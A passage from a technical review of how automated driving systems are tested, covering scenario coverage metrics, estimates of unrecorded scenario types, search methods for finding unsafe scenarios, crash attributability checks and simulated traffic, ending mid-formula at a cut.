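Coverage also depends on the chosen bin width. Shekar and Arab's seven speeds run from 20 to 50 km/h in steps of 5. If they had counted every whole-number speed in that range, they would have covered 7 of 31 values, or 23%. Wider bins are easier to fill, but the outcome can change within one. In the van example, with the pedestrian 20 metres away, the competent and careful model driver needs about 17 metres to stop at 31 km/h but 21 metres at 36 km/h, and so hits the pedestrian at the higher speed. One test at 31 km/h would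 fill a bin running from 30 to 40 km/h without showing that collision.

De Gelder and colleagues describe a way to measure coverage without fixed bins. Each scenario covers a small ellipsoid around its parameter values, and they estimate the total by fitting a curve to the growth of the covered space. Testers would need infinite data to reach 100%, as one should expect with continuous parameters. However, they still have to choose the size of the ellipsoids, which has much the same effect as choosing the width of the bins.

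### ODD attributes and types of scenario

Bins describe variation within one logical scenario. To check coverage of a whole ODD, testers can tag each scenario with terms such as "rain", "night" or "roundabout" and count how many of the ODD's tags appear in the collection. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) proposes metrics of this kind, and ISO 34504 supplies suitable tags. These metrics can reveal obvious gaps, such as a lack of tunnel scenarios when the ODD includes tunnels, but they don't show whether conditions appear in combination. For example, a rainy daytime scenario and a dry night-time one cover both "rain" and "night", even if the collection has no rainy night. Another metric in de Gelder and colleagues' review divides the ODD into logical scenarios and checks their parameters one at a time, so it has the same weakness.

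Long simulated drives can still leave gaps in coverage. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that routes chosen at random on a map are unlikely to include enough roundabouts. Testers therefore have to pick rare road layouts deliberately before they vary the traffic.

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) counts combinations of features instead of single tags. Software identifies each feature with a logical rule. For example, a car counts as driving through a junction if its road belongs to a junction in at least 80% of the recorded moments. With n independent features, there are 2ⁿ classes of scenario. Arranging the features in a tree removes impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a single-lane road, and coverage is measured as a percentage of the remaining classes.

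The researchers recorded 100 five-minute runs in CARLA, with up to 200 vehicles in each, and analysed every run once from each vehicle's point of view. This gave 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. They then measured the coverage of that driving with several trees:

| Features in the tree | Classes observed |
|---|---|
| Driving in relation to roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Environmental conditions and traffic density | 97% |
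| Driving in relation to other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The full tree has about 5,000 classes, and 3,702 of them never occurred. More driving of the same kind would fill the gaps slowly, because most of it repeats common situations. With the fourth tree in the table, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three-quarters of the segments. The 26% may understate the true coverage, because the tree's class count is an upper limit, and some classes may never occur on any road. A list of 3,702 missing classes is too long to be useful, so the researchers also listed pairs of features that never occurred together, such as a stop sign and heavy traffic. Testers can write scenarios for these pairs directly.

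In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represent each moment of traffic as a graph whose nodes are road users and whose edges record whether one is following another, driving beside it or coming the other way. A graph can accommodate a varying number of road users more easily than a fixed list of parameters can. The researchers drew 18 small graphs of typical situations by hand, such as a cut-in or a line of cars at an intersection, and used software to search for these patterns in larger scenes. They compared 17,000 recorded scenes from six American cities in the Argoverse 2 dataset with 2,050 scenes they generated in CARLA.

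The 18 patterns accounted for only 62% of the nodes, leaving out more than a third of the road users. The comparison also showed gaps in the simulated traffic. Four-vehicle cut-outs at intersections, in which a car leaves its lane and reveals the one ahead of it, appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in simulation, at 42.3% against 31.8%. Even in situations that both datasets contained, some speeds common on real roads were almost absent from the simulation. The script that generated the traffic caused these gaps, and a better script in the same simulator could close them.

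Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn each graph into a list of 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar lists. Testers could then look for recorded scenes with no close match in simulation, without drawing patterns by hand. They support this method with plots and examples of neighbouring scenes but give no coverage figure, so it is less developed than the pattern search.

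### Coverage of what the system does

Lists of roads, weather and traffic leave out the car's own behaviour, which can prevent the intended test from happening. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, give the example of a lane-change test in which a more cautious version of the software never changes lanes. In later work, Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing and that every new system needs new test cases, so even a complete collection of recordings would not test a new system completely.

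De Gelder and colleagues describe three coverage metrics for the system itself. State coverage is the share of predefined states that the system reached during testing. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons in the system's neural networks that at least one test activated. Parameter coverage applies to systems that make decisions with adjustable rules. A scenario covers a parameter if changing its value by a set amount changes the simulation's result. For example, if the car drives identically whether its minimum gap is two metres or four, the scenario does not cover the minimum-gap parameter.

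Neuron and parameter coverage can reveal parts of the system that no test has used, but measuring them requires access to the system's internals, which outside testers often lack. Activating a neuron is also a weak test of it, because the same neuron may be active both when the car recognises a pedestrian and when it mistakes one for a pole.

### Coverage in generated worlds

World models are neural networks that generate a car's surroundings as it drives, often from a written prompt. They make it harder to know what a test contained, because a tester may ask for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only cars. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage at three stages. Requested coverage records the conditions testers asked for, realised coverage records what happened, and valid coverage counts only plausible events, leaving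 out duplicates and simulator errors. If testers request 20 conditions, 16 occur, and 12 occur in valid runs, realised coverage is 80% and valid coverage is 60%.

The researchers first applied the method to 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator. They labelled 690 of them, or 57%, as artefacts, meaning events caused by the simulation and not by the driving. They then compared ways of choosing 100 events as evidence:

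| Selection method | Feature coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage alone filled more than half of the selection with events that reveal nothing about the car. WM-Cov avoided this, and its coverage was only 1.4 percentage points lower. But its scoring already penalises events that look like artefacts, so the zero in the last row is better evidence that good labels help than that WM-Cov can detect bad events.

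Some categories are harder to label well than others. In a check of 141 sampled events, all artefacts were labelled correctly, but exact agreement across all categories was only 41%, mainly because of disputes over what counted as a duplicate. The researchers did this check themselves, so it was not independent.

In a second experiment, Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs from DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images, using two driving systems and six prompts. It returned 304 complete runs and 56 partial ones. Longer runs were more often incomplete. UniAD, one of the driving systems, completed 84 of 90 five-second runs but only 58 of 90 lasting 7.5 seconds. Counting requests as tests would have hidden the incomplete runs. The experiment did not assess how realistic the images were, so a complete "rainy dusk" run may not have shown convincing rain.

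### Estimating what nobody has recorded

A coverage percentage can't reveal a type of scenario that is missing from the list. Testers can look for missing types in recorded traffic, but they need to know whether they have recorded enough. One approach in de Gelder and colleagues' review is to check whether extra data still change the fitted probability distributions. Another is to count distinct sequences of manoeuvres until the count levels off. Neither gives a percentage, because nobody knows the final total, and it is hard to say when the data are sufficient.

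Hauer and colleagues check whether a list of scenario types is complete by treating it as a coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set. They add an imaginary, unseen type, give it a probability, and scale down the others to keep the total at 1. They then simulate the collection many times to find how many recorded scenarios are needed for a 95% chance of seeing every type. If they have more real recordings than that and no new type has appeared, they conclude that the list includes every type at least as likely as the imaginary one.

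Detecting a missing type that makes up one scenario in 1,000 took about 3,000 samples in three of the four distributions. For a type that makes up one in 10,000, it took about 30,000. Both figures are roughly 3 divided by the type's probability, the same calculation that gave 275 million failure-free miles. The fourth distribution required 46,000 samples even for the one-in-1,000 type, because it also contained known types as rare as one in 10,000 and the method continues sampling until it finds those too.

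The experiments demonstrate how the calculation works, but they don't establish that any real list of scenario types is complete. Hauer and colleagues invented three of the four distributions. The fourth came from real driving, but its six types were fixed by hand, so no new type could appear. The method also assumes that samples are independent, which isn't true of a thousand scenarios recorded on one road during one rainy evening.

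Testers must also decide how rare a type of scenario has to be before they can ignore it. If each mile of driving yields one scenario, a type with a probability of one in 100,000 would occur about 40 times a week in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

The Good-Turing estimate avoids that choice by estimating the combined probability of everything unseen:

unseen probability ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

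If one scenario is removed from the recordings, its type will be missing from the rest only if it was seen just once. The share of such scenarios therefore estimates the chance that the next scenario will be of a new type. The formula also follows from Good's general method, as *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* describes it. With N observations, N₁ types seen once and N₀ unseen types, each unseen type gets a probability of N₁ / (N₀ × N). Multiplying by N₀ gives a total of N₁ / N, so testers do not need to know how many types are missing.

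Suppose a team records 10,000 scenarios of 120 types, and 30 of the types appear exactly once. An estimated 30 / 10,000 = 0.3% of further scenarios, or about one in 333, will be of a type the team has never recorded. The team could still report 100% coverage if it had tested all 120 known types.

One recording is rarely enough to build a good test. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that machine-learning developers have seen too few times to rely on. If 20 of the 120 types appeared exactly twice, Good's method would give the types seen once a combined probability of 2 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.4%. Adding the 0.3% for unseen types, an estimated 0.7% of future scenarios would belong to types recorded at most once.

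The estimate is valid only if future driving resembles the recordings, so it does not apply to a new city. It also depends on how finely the team divides scenarios into types. If the team merged its 120 types into six broad ones, probably none would appear only once, and the estimate would drop to zero even though the traffic had not changed. As *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes, results of this kind apply only to the total. The missing 0.3% could be 30 types that each make up one scenario in 10,000, or 3,000 types that each make up one in a million.

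### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that the number of rare types could decide whether testing works at all. He compares two imaginary cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and each drives a billion test miles:

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
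| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met during testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | With luck, no more surprises | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds of rare event, the engineers could fix everything they found and the car would be only 1% better. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because events that are individually rare add up to a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, warns that a heavy tail could keep a process of driving, failing and fixing from working.

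Koopman chose the numbers as an illustration, so the argument is conditional on them. Testers could find out which car theirs resembles by counting how often each kind of surprise recurs. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would appear exactly once in a billion miles. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 or so surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the Good-Turing estimate would correctly predict a new kind about every million miles.

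Ordinary objects can also combine into rare situations. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* illustrates this with a stop sign. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the sign's fixed pole, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A database could contain thousands of stop signs, poles and pedestrians and still lack this distinction.

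One weakness of the arithmetic is its assumption that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Suppose instead the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member fixes its whole family. Each family would appear about once in a billion miles. Testing would reveal about 63% of the families, and the distance between surprises would rise from 1 million to 2.7 million miles. How much testing can improve a car therefore depends heavily on how many kinds of surprise each repair fixes.

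Developers are counting on repairs to work widely. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from the driving-system maker Mobileye, describes using generative AI to identify rare failures and create training data for them. Koopman replies that retraining does not always work, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

School bus incidents also raise the question of how many failures are due to rare situations. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi incidents, including those with school buses, involve relatively common situations. Likewise, few crashes in the study that Liu and colleagues cite followed anything unusual. Koopman answers that an edge case is anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. But he also treats every mistake that is not an equipment defect as an edge case by definition,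 so no crash could count as evidence against his view. His argument is stronger if it means that once developers have fixed the common failures, the rare ones will make up most of the remaining risk.

Safety also does not require finding every rare case. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest monitoring cars on the road and responding to near misses before a similar event causes a loss. This works best if surprises occur one at a time, but they caution that several may occur together. For instance, a power cut could put many robotaxis in trouble at once.

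Robotaxi companies also have people who help the cars remotely in situations the software cannot resolve. Koopman considers this necessary for now, since it could get a car safely through a situation that no test included. It still depends on the car detecting that it needs help, and he notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in such situations.

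## How tests are chosen to find unsafe scenarios

A coverage measure counts every untested combination equally, although some are far more likely than others to end in a crash. Testers who want to find failures can instead run a test in a simulator, score how dangerous it was, and use the score to choose the next one. Methods differ in what they score and how they use the scores.

### Random sampling and evolutionary search

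In random sampling, testers draw each case from the parameter ranges independently of earlier results. The method is simple, many computers can share the work, and most studies use it as a baseline. However, it takes many runs when failures are rare. If one case in 10,000 fails, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. At CARLA's 20 to 25 seconds per test, that takes seven to nine days on one machine.

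Evolutionary search, usually a genetic algorithm, keeps a group of tests and improves it over several rounds. After each round, the most dangerous tests become "parents". The algorithm makes new tests by swapping parameter values between parents (crossover) and changing values slightly at random (mutation). Fuzzing is an older software-testing technique that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs. Many fuzzers for automated driving use a genetic algorithm to choose the alterations.

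In this example, a car cuts in ahead of an ADS and then holds its speed. Testers vary the gap from 5 to 40 metres and the closing speed (how much faster the ADS is going than the car) from 0 to 10 metres per second. The imaginary ADS is faulty because it starts braking only after 1.5 seconds, and then brakes gently, at 4 metres per second squared. Each run's score is its lowest time to collision (TTC), so a lower score means a more dangerous run.

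| Round | Gap | Closing speed | Where the test came from | Lowest TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 m | 4 m/s | Random | 7.25 s |
| 1 | 12 m | 2 m/s | Random | 4.50 s |
| 1 | 30 m | 8 m/s | Random | 2.25 s |
| 1 | 18 m | 5 m/s | Random | 2.10 s |
| 2 | 30 m | 5 m/s | Swap | 4.50 s |
| 2 | 18 m | 8 m/s | Swap | Crash |
| 2 | 26 m | 9 m/s | Change to 30 m, 8 m/s | 1.09 s |
| 2 | 16 m | 6 m/s | Change to 18 m, 5 m/s | 1.12 s |
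| 3 | 26 m | 8 m/s | Swap | 1.73 s |
| 3 | 18 m | 9 m/s | Swap | Crash |
| 3 | 17 m | 8 m/s | Change to 18 m, 8 m/s | Crash |
| 3 | 20 m | 10 m/s | Change to 26 m, 9 m/s | Crash |

The first round finds no crash. Its two lowest-scoring tests become parents. Combining the short gap of one with the high closing speed of the other produces a crash in the second round. At 8 metres per second, this ADS covers 12 metres of the gap before it brakes and 8 metres while braking, so it needs 20 metres but has only 18. In the third round, three of the four tests end in a crash.

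A genetic search runs every test in the group once per round, so 50 tests over 100 rounds take 5,000 runs, or about 28 to 35 hours at CARLA's pace. Crossover works only if combining two dangerous tests tends to make a more dangerous one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Li, Sifakis and colleagues, points out that nothing guarantees this, so the search can miss the worst case.

### Bayesian optimisation

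Bayesian optimisation suits simulations so slow that testers can afford only tens or hundreds of runs. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untested case x, the model gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is larger far from the tested cases. One common rule is to run the case with the lowest value of

μ(x) − κσ(x),

where κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose the model predicts a TTC of 0.5 seconds, with an uncertainty of 0.1, for a case close to a known near miss. For a case in an untested corner it predicts 1.2 seconds, with an uncertainty of 0.6. With κ = 2 the values are 0.3 and 0, so testers run the corner case, refit the model and choose again.

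Fitting an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tests, which is negligible for a hundred tests but long for tens of thousands. The method also works poorly with many parameters, because most cases are then far from any tested one. Sudden jumps in the score are another problem, because standard models are based on the assumption that similar cases score similarly. For example, an ADS might brake at a gap of 19 metres but change lanes at 20. The technique dates back to at least 2019 in driving research. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) cites a conference paper from that year on using it to identify test cases.

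Other statistical models can save simulator time. In *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, Neelofar and Aleti (2022) trained classifiers that use a test's features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, to predict whether it will be unsafe. Testers can then start by simulating the tests most likely to be unsafe. The predictions are based on past results, so a software update can make them outdated.

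### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the lowest TTC may return a crash that would almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable path to a failure. At every time step, an algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's walking speed or an error in a sensor reading. A separate model gives the probability p of each disturbance. The algorithm usually learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying many sequences and favouring choices that earned a high total reward:

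total reward = Σ log p(disturbance at step t) − a large penalty if the run ends without a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest reward is also the most probable one. For example, a pedestrian might cause a crash by sprinting suddenly, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or by hesitating briefly twice, with a probability of 1 in 20 each time. The two hesitations together have a probability of 1 in 400, so they earn a higher reward (about −6.0, compared with −9.2 for the sprint).

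Training often takes thousands of runs, and testers may have to repeat it after the ADS changes. The result also depends on the accuracy of the probability model. If that model makes hesitation too rare, the algorithm will return the sprint. The algorithm may also converge on one path and miss other failures. The failure rate includes every path to a crash, so testers estimate it by weighted sampling rather than from the probability of one path.

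### Comparisons on the same systems

A genetic algorithm usually sets the other car's moves before the run, so that car has the drawbacks of any scripted actor. A trained opponent can respond during the run, and *MARL-OT* (2025) gives this as its reason for guiding a fuzzer with reinforcement learning. *Dynasto* (2026) combines the two approaches by first training an opponent with reinforcement learning, then replaying the opponent's moves while a genetic algorithm searches for starting conditions.

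In *Dynasto*'s experiments on two driving systems, a genetic algorithm found more failures than random sampling on both, with a large effect size. Evolutionary search also outperformed random search at choosing the starting conditions for a trained opponent. The evidence on adaptive stress testing is more limited. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports, in a review of earlier work, that the genetic-algorithm tool AV-Fuzzer found a broader range of serious violations than adaptive stress testing or random fuzzing. The value of that advantage depends on who was at fault in the crashes, and other cars were at fault in most of the crashes AV-Fuzzer found.

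The most detailed recent experiment is in *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested the planning software of Apollo 7.0, an open-source Level 4 system from the Chinese company Baidu. Unlike most tools, which treat an ADS as a black box, *SafePlanner* uses Apollo's code to find which driving situations it distinguishes and which can follow one another. Combining 30 transitions between situations with up to 32 behaviours of one other car gave 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then varied the other car's position, manoeuvre and speed.

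In 20,635 tests, SafePlanner recorded 520 hazardous behaviours. The team manually traced these to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. At most 113 of the 520 involved a collision. The total also includes cases where the car stopped indefinitely or failed its task.

One of these faults could leave the car stuck at a stop sign. Apollo stops at a sign by placing a virtual wall in front of the car, and only its stop-sign mode can remove the wall. If the system recalculated its route just after the front of the car had crossed the line, it switched to ordinary lane following, so the wall stayed and the car never moved again. In another case, Apollo detected a stopped vehicle about 20 metres away, which should have been enough room to stop. But its path optimisation prioritised ride comfort and prevented full braking, and the car hit the vehicle. The researchers patched four of the 15 causes,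 and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects.

For the comparison, the team gave each method nine hours:

| Method | Distinct faults found |
|---|---|
| SafePlanner | 10 |
| Genetic algorithm with random starting scenarios | 7 |
| SafePlanner's starting scenarios without the genetic algorithm | 7 |
| Random | 4 |

Knowledge of the code therefore helped as much as the search did, although with counts this small, a difference of three could be partly luck. The score may also have made the search less effective. It averages the distance to the other car over the whole run, along with two measures of how well the car keeps to its lane. A car that follows at 30 metres throughout has a lower average distance than one that spends 29 seconds at 40 metres and one second at 1 metre, even though the second car had the near miss.

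### Why the lowest time to collision misleads

Searches generally produce many versions of the same failure, as with the 520 hazardous behaviours that had 15 causes. In the cut-in example, a crash gets the lowest possible score and becomes a parent, and small changes to it create near-copies. The crash at 18 metres and 8 metres per second led to one at 17 metres and 8 metres per second, which gives the engineers no new information.

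The search also moves towards crashes that even a careful human driver could not avoid. The careful driver modelled in UN Regulation 157 reacts and brakes faster than the faulty ADS. Because the other car holds its speed, the gap this driver needs can be calculated by using the closing speed in the formula for stopping distance. The gap is 15.7 metres at 8 metres per second, 18.3 at 9 and 21.0 at 10. The model driver would have avoided the crashes at 18 and 17 metres, which are near-copies of each other. It would have crashed in the other two cases, so those crashes are not evidence of a fault.

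If testers ranked the crashes by impact speed, further rounds would make this worse. The search would move towards a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, which leaves half a second before contact. Even a perfect ADS with ordinary brakes would fail that test.

Random sampling has the same problem if the ranges are too wide. If testers drew gaps and closing speeds evenly from the ranges in this example, about 21% of tests would end in a crash, and the model driver would also crash in about 70% of those. If only the crashes that the model driver would avoid count against the ADS, reporting the total number of crashes would overstate its failures more than threefold.

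### Diversity, realism and avoidability

One remedy for near-copies is to reward tests for being different:

score = lowest TTC − λ × distance to the nearest crash already found

Suppose testers scale both ranges to a length of 1 and set λ to 1 second. The near-copy at 17 metres and 8 metres per second is 0.03 from the original crash, so it scores −0.03. A crash at 10 metres and 5 metres per second, which the model driver would avoid, is 0.38 away and scores −0.38, so the search keeps this crash instead.

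*Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats each test as the centre of a small sphere of similar cases. New spheres repel one another and the old ones, which keeps the tests varied. Testing stops when the spheres fill a chosen share of the space of possible scenarios.

But different parameter values can expose the same fault. The crashes at 18 metres and at 10 metres both happen because the ADS brakes late and gently, so one repair would fix both. Testers still have to group failures by cause, which Kim and colleagues did using Apollo's internal messages and the simulator's data.

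Realism constraints exclude tests in which other road users do impossible or wildly improbable things. The simplest constraints cap acceleration and how abruptly it changes. Testers can also lower a test's score for improbable behaviour, or generate the behaviour with a model trained on real traffic. Even when each simulated crash is plausible, the mix of crashes can be unrealistic. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi) compared simulated crashes of Apollo with reports of real automated-vehicle crashes in California. Individual simulated crashes resembled real ones, but the proportions of attributes such as weather, lighting and collision type differed significantly.

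An avoidability check replays each crash with a reference driver in place of the ADS, while the other car repeats its movements exactly. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, attribute a crash to the ADS only if

the ADS crashes and the reference driver does not.

Their generator, CARS, continually reassesses which nearby car poses the greatest threat and takes control of it. A diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples, proposes that car's movements. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to create conflicts. The researchers tested research planners in scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, and applied the same check to crashes from other generators:

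| Generator | Crashes the reference driver would avoid | Time the attacking car spends exceeding physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The CARS share is 362 of 408 crashes. SafeSim's share is much less certain because it comes from only about 29 crashes. The CARS share changed little when the planner under test changed, staying at 86% or above.

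The choice of reference driver affects the results more. With two alternative models, the share of CARS crashes attributed to the planner was 80% and 97%, and all three models gave the same attribution in 74% of crashes. The reference drivers can only brake, so steering might still prevent a crash they fail to avoid. This may partly explain why the share attributed to the planner fell to 57.5% at German roundabouts, where cars often approach each other from the side. CARS also controls only one attacker at a time and no pedestrians or cyclists.

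Xiao and colleagues describe attributable crashes as the target of the training, but their reward is for approaching and hitting the tested car and has no term for avoidability. They check avoidability afterwards. The high share of attributable crashes therefore seems to come from how the attacker moves. When they gave the attacker a simpler model that could represent only one kind of manoeuvre at each step, the share fell to 45%.

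### Crashes generated by language and diffusion models

Many recent scenario generators start with a model of ordinary traffic and adjust it to make crashes more likely. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that this often relies on hand-written objectives that make the behaviour less natural. Their method learns from records of human crashes what risky situations look like, and shifts a model of normal driving towards them.

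*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, which also draws on crashes by human drivers. A model that can interpret images and text examines a nuScenes scene and identifies a car that could plausibly cause a crash. CrashSim then retrieves a similar real crash, adapts its timing and movements to the scene, and uses the result to guide a diffusion model that generates the traffic.

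CrashSim is meant to reproduce how people behave before an impact. In real crashes, drivers usually notice the danger and brake, but the attacking cars in two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, mostly kept accelerating. CrashSim's drivers were more realistic, with emergency reactions taking up 22% of the sequence, compared with 32% in real crashes. Without the retrieved crashes, CrashSim's share fell to 12%.

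CrashSim's mix of crash types was also close to the real one. About 9% of the generated crashes would have to change type to match the real proportions (a total variation distance of 0.093). Without the model that interprets the scene, about 28% would have to change (a distance of 0.281). The real proportions come from records of human drivers' crashes, though, and share the limits of those records.

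Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to generate more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, then tested five research planners on them. The planners performed almost identically in ordinary nuScenes traffic, where the best and worst scores differed by 0.08 on a normalised scale, but the difference was 0.58 in the generated scenarios. A planner trained to imitate human drivers often reacted late or not at all, especially when the car ahead braked. A rule-based planner swerved and braked so harshly that it became unstable.

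The set is therefore useful for telling planners apart, but it doesn't show how many of the crashes were the planners' fault. The researchers treat the high share of frontal impacts as typical of crashes that the tested car causes. Replaying each crash with a reference driver would be stronger evidence, because a frontal impact can also happen when the car had no time to avoid it.

### The case against most search methods

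Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that many published test methods are ineffective or invalid. An effective method finds faults quickly, cheaply and comprehensively. A valid one neither fails an ADS for an impossible task nor passes it by luck. They collected analyses of the crashes that several tools had reported:

| Test method | Crashes | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
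| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |

Different teams did these analyses on different driving systems, so the table can't be used to rank the tools. It does show that a raw crash count can be almost meaningless. Near-copies inflate the counts further. A tool called DoppelTest produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that should not have affected the car's driving.

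A careless ADS can also pass by luck. Suppose it merges without looking, at the same speed as a car on the main road, and each car occupies the merge area from 5 metres before the merge point to 5 metres after it. They collide only if their starting distances from the merge point differ by no more than 10 metres. In every other test, the ADS passes without reacting to anything. Li, Sifakis and colleagues therefore want tests that an ADS will fail if it doesn't change its speed.

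They solve this by testing short conflicts in which the ADS has to give way and everyone else obeys the law. Testers can then calculate the hardest case that is still possible. If the ADS needs 3 seconds to reach the crossing point and the speed limit is 50 km/h, an approaching car at the limit covers about 42 metres in that time. The ADS must wait if the car is closer than that, and can go if the car is further away and there is room to stop behind any vehicle ahead. They tested eight open-source driving systems on cases around this boundary. Each one sometimes went when it should have waited, and did so in at least two of the four types of conflict. One system did this in 71.5% of tests at junctions with yield signs.

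The experiments also challenge two assumptions behind most testing. The first is that an ADS that passes a hard test will pass easier versions of it. Five of the eight systems failed easier versions of tests they had passed, and some crashed when the approaching car was further away. The second assumption is that a system that passes a test would also pass one started from any point partway through it. CARLA's built-in autopilot crossed a junction safely from a starting speed of 5 metres per second, reaching 6.3 metres per second on the way. When a new test began from that point, with the same speed and positions, the autopilot accelerated less and hit the approaching car. Random variation between runs may explain some of these reversals, but seven of the eight systems also braked inconsistently in this sense.

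CARS addresses part of the criticism by checking whether a careful driver could have avoided each crash. If another car runs a stop sign and a careful driver would have braked in time, CARS attributes the crash to the ADS. Li, Sifakis and colleagues would not, because they count only situations in which others obey the rules. Their approach makes blame clearer, but it leaves out rule-breaking by others, a common danger that the UN's principle of foreseeable and preventable harm covers. Song and colleagues note that unavoidable crashes can also be worth testing, since impact speed still matters.

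The inconsistent behaviour affects any method that infers the results of untested cases from tested ones, and checks on blame do not address it. Ge and colleagues, for example, use spheres on the assumption that similar cases have the same outcome. An inconsistent ADS may pass at a gap of 20 metres and still crash at 25, so testers have to run the easier cases as well.

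## How continuous simulated traffic is built

A traffic simulation advances in short steps, often a tenth of a second long. At each step the program holds the state, meaning every road user's position, speed and heading. A model of each simulated driver turns this state into a probability distribution over possible next actions, and the program draws one action from it. For example, a driver 20 metres behind the ADS might hold speed with a probability of 0.90, slow down with 0.09 and accelerate with 0.01. The ADS chooses its own action, the program updates the state, and the next step begins.

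In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) divide this work among three programs. Their open-source traffic simulator, also called TeraSim, moves the surrounding road users. A physics simulator such as CARLA generates camera and lidar (laser distance sensor) data from the scene. The ADS responds with throttle, brake and steering commands, and the physics simulator calculates the car's new position. TeraSim then reads that position and moves the traffic again, so the other drivers respond to what the ADS just did.

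Liu and colleagues write s(k) for the state at step k and u(k) for the other road users' actions. If these actions depend only on the current state, the probability of a whole run is

P(x) = P(s(0)) × P(u(0) | s(0)) × P(u(1) | s(1)) × …

Testers can use this product to calculate how unusual a run was, which they need to know when they make dangerous moves more frequent and later correct for the increase.

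### Why replayed traffic goes wrong

The easiest way to fill a simulated road is to replay a recording of real traffic and let the ADS drive one of the cars. The traffic stays realistic as long as the ADS drives as the original driver did.

Suppose in the recording two cars travel 20 metres apart at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and neither brakes. The ADS replaces the car in front, detects a child near the kerb and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The recorded car behind keeps its speed, so after t seconds it has closed the gap by 1.5t² metres. It hits the ADS after 3.7 seconds, going about 11 metres per second faster. A real driver who reacted after one second and braked just as hard would have stopped 5 metres behind the ADS, so the crash results from the replay and not from careless driving by the ADS.

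Replay can also make an ADS look better than it is. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge, the replayed car will slow down even when the ADS hesitates, leaving a gap that a real driver might have closed.

Reactive agents avoid both errors because they choose each action from the current state. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, which describes a public contest for traffic models, gives the same reason for using reactive agents. But a reactive agent is only as realistic as its driver model.

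### Rules, fitted models and learned traffic

Traffic engineers have been writing rules for simulated drivers for decades. A common car-following rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, calculates acceleration from the driver's speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the closing speed Δv:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

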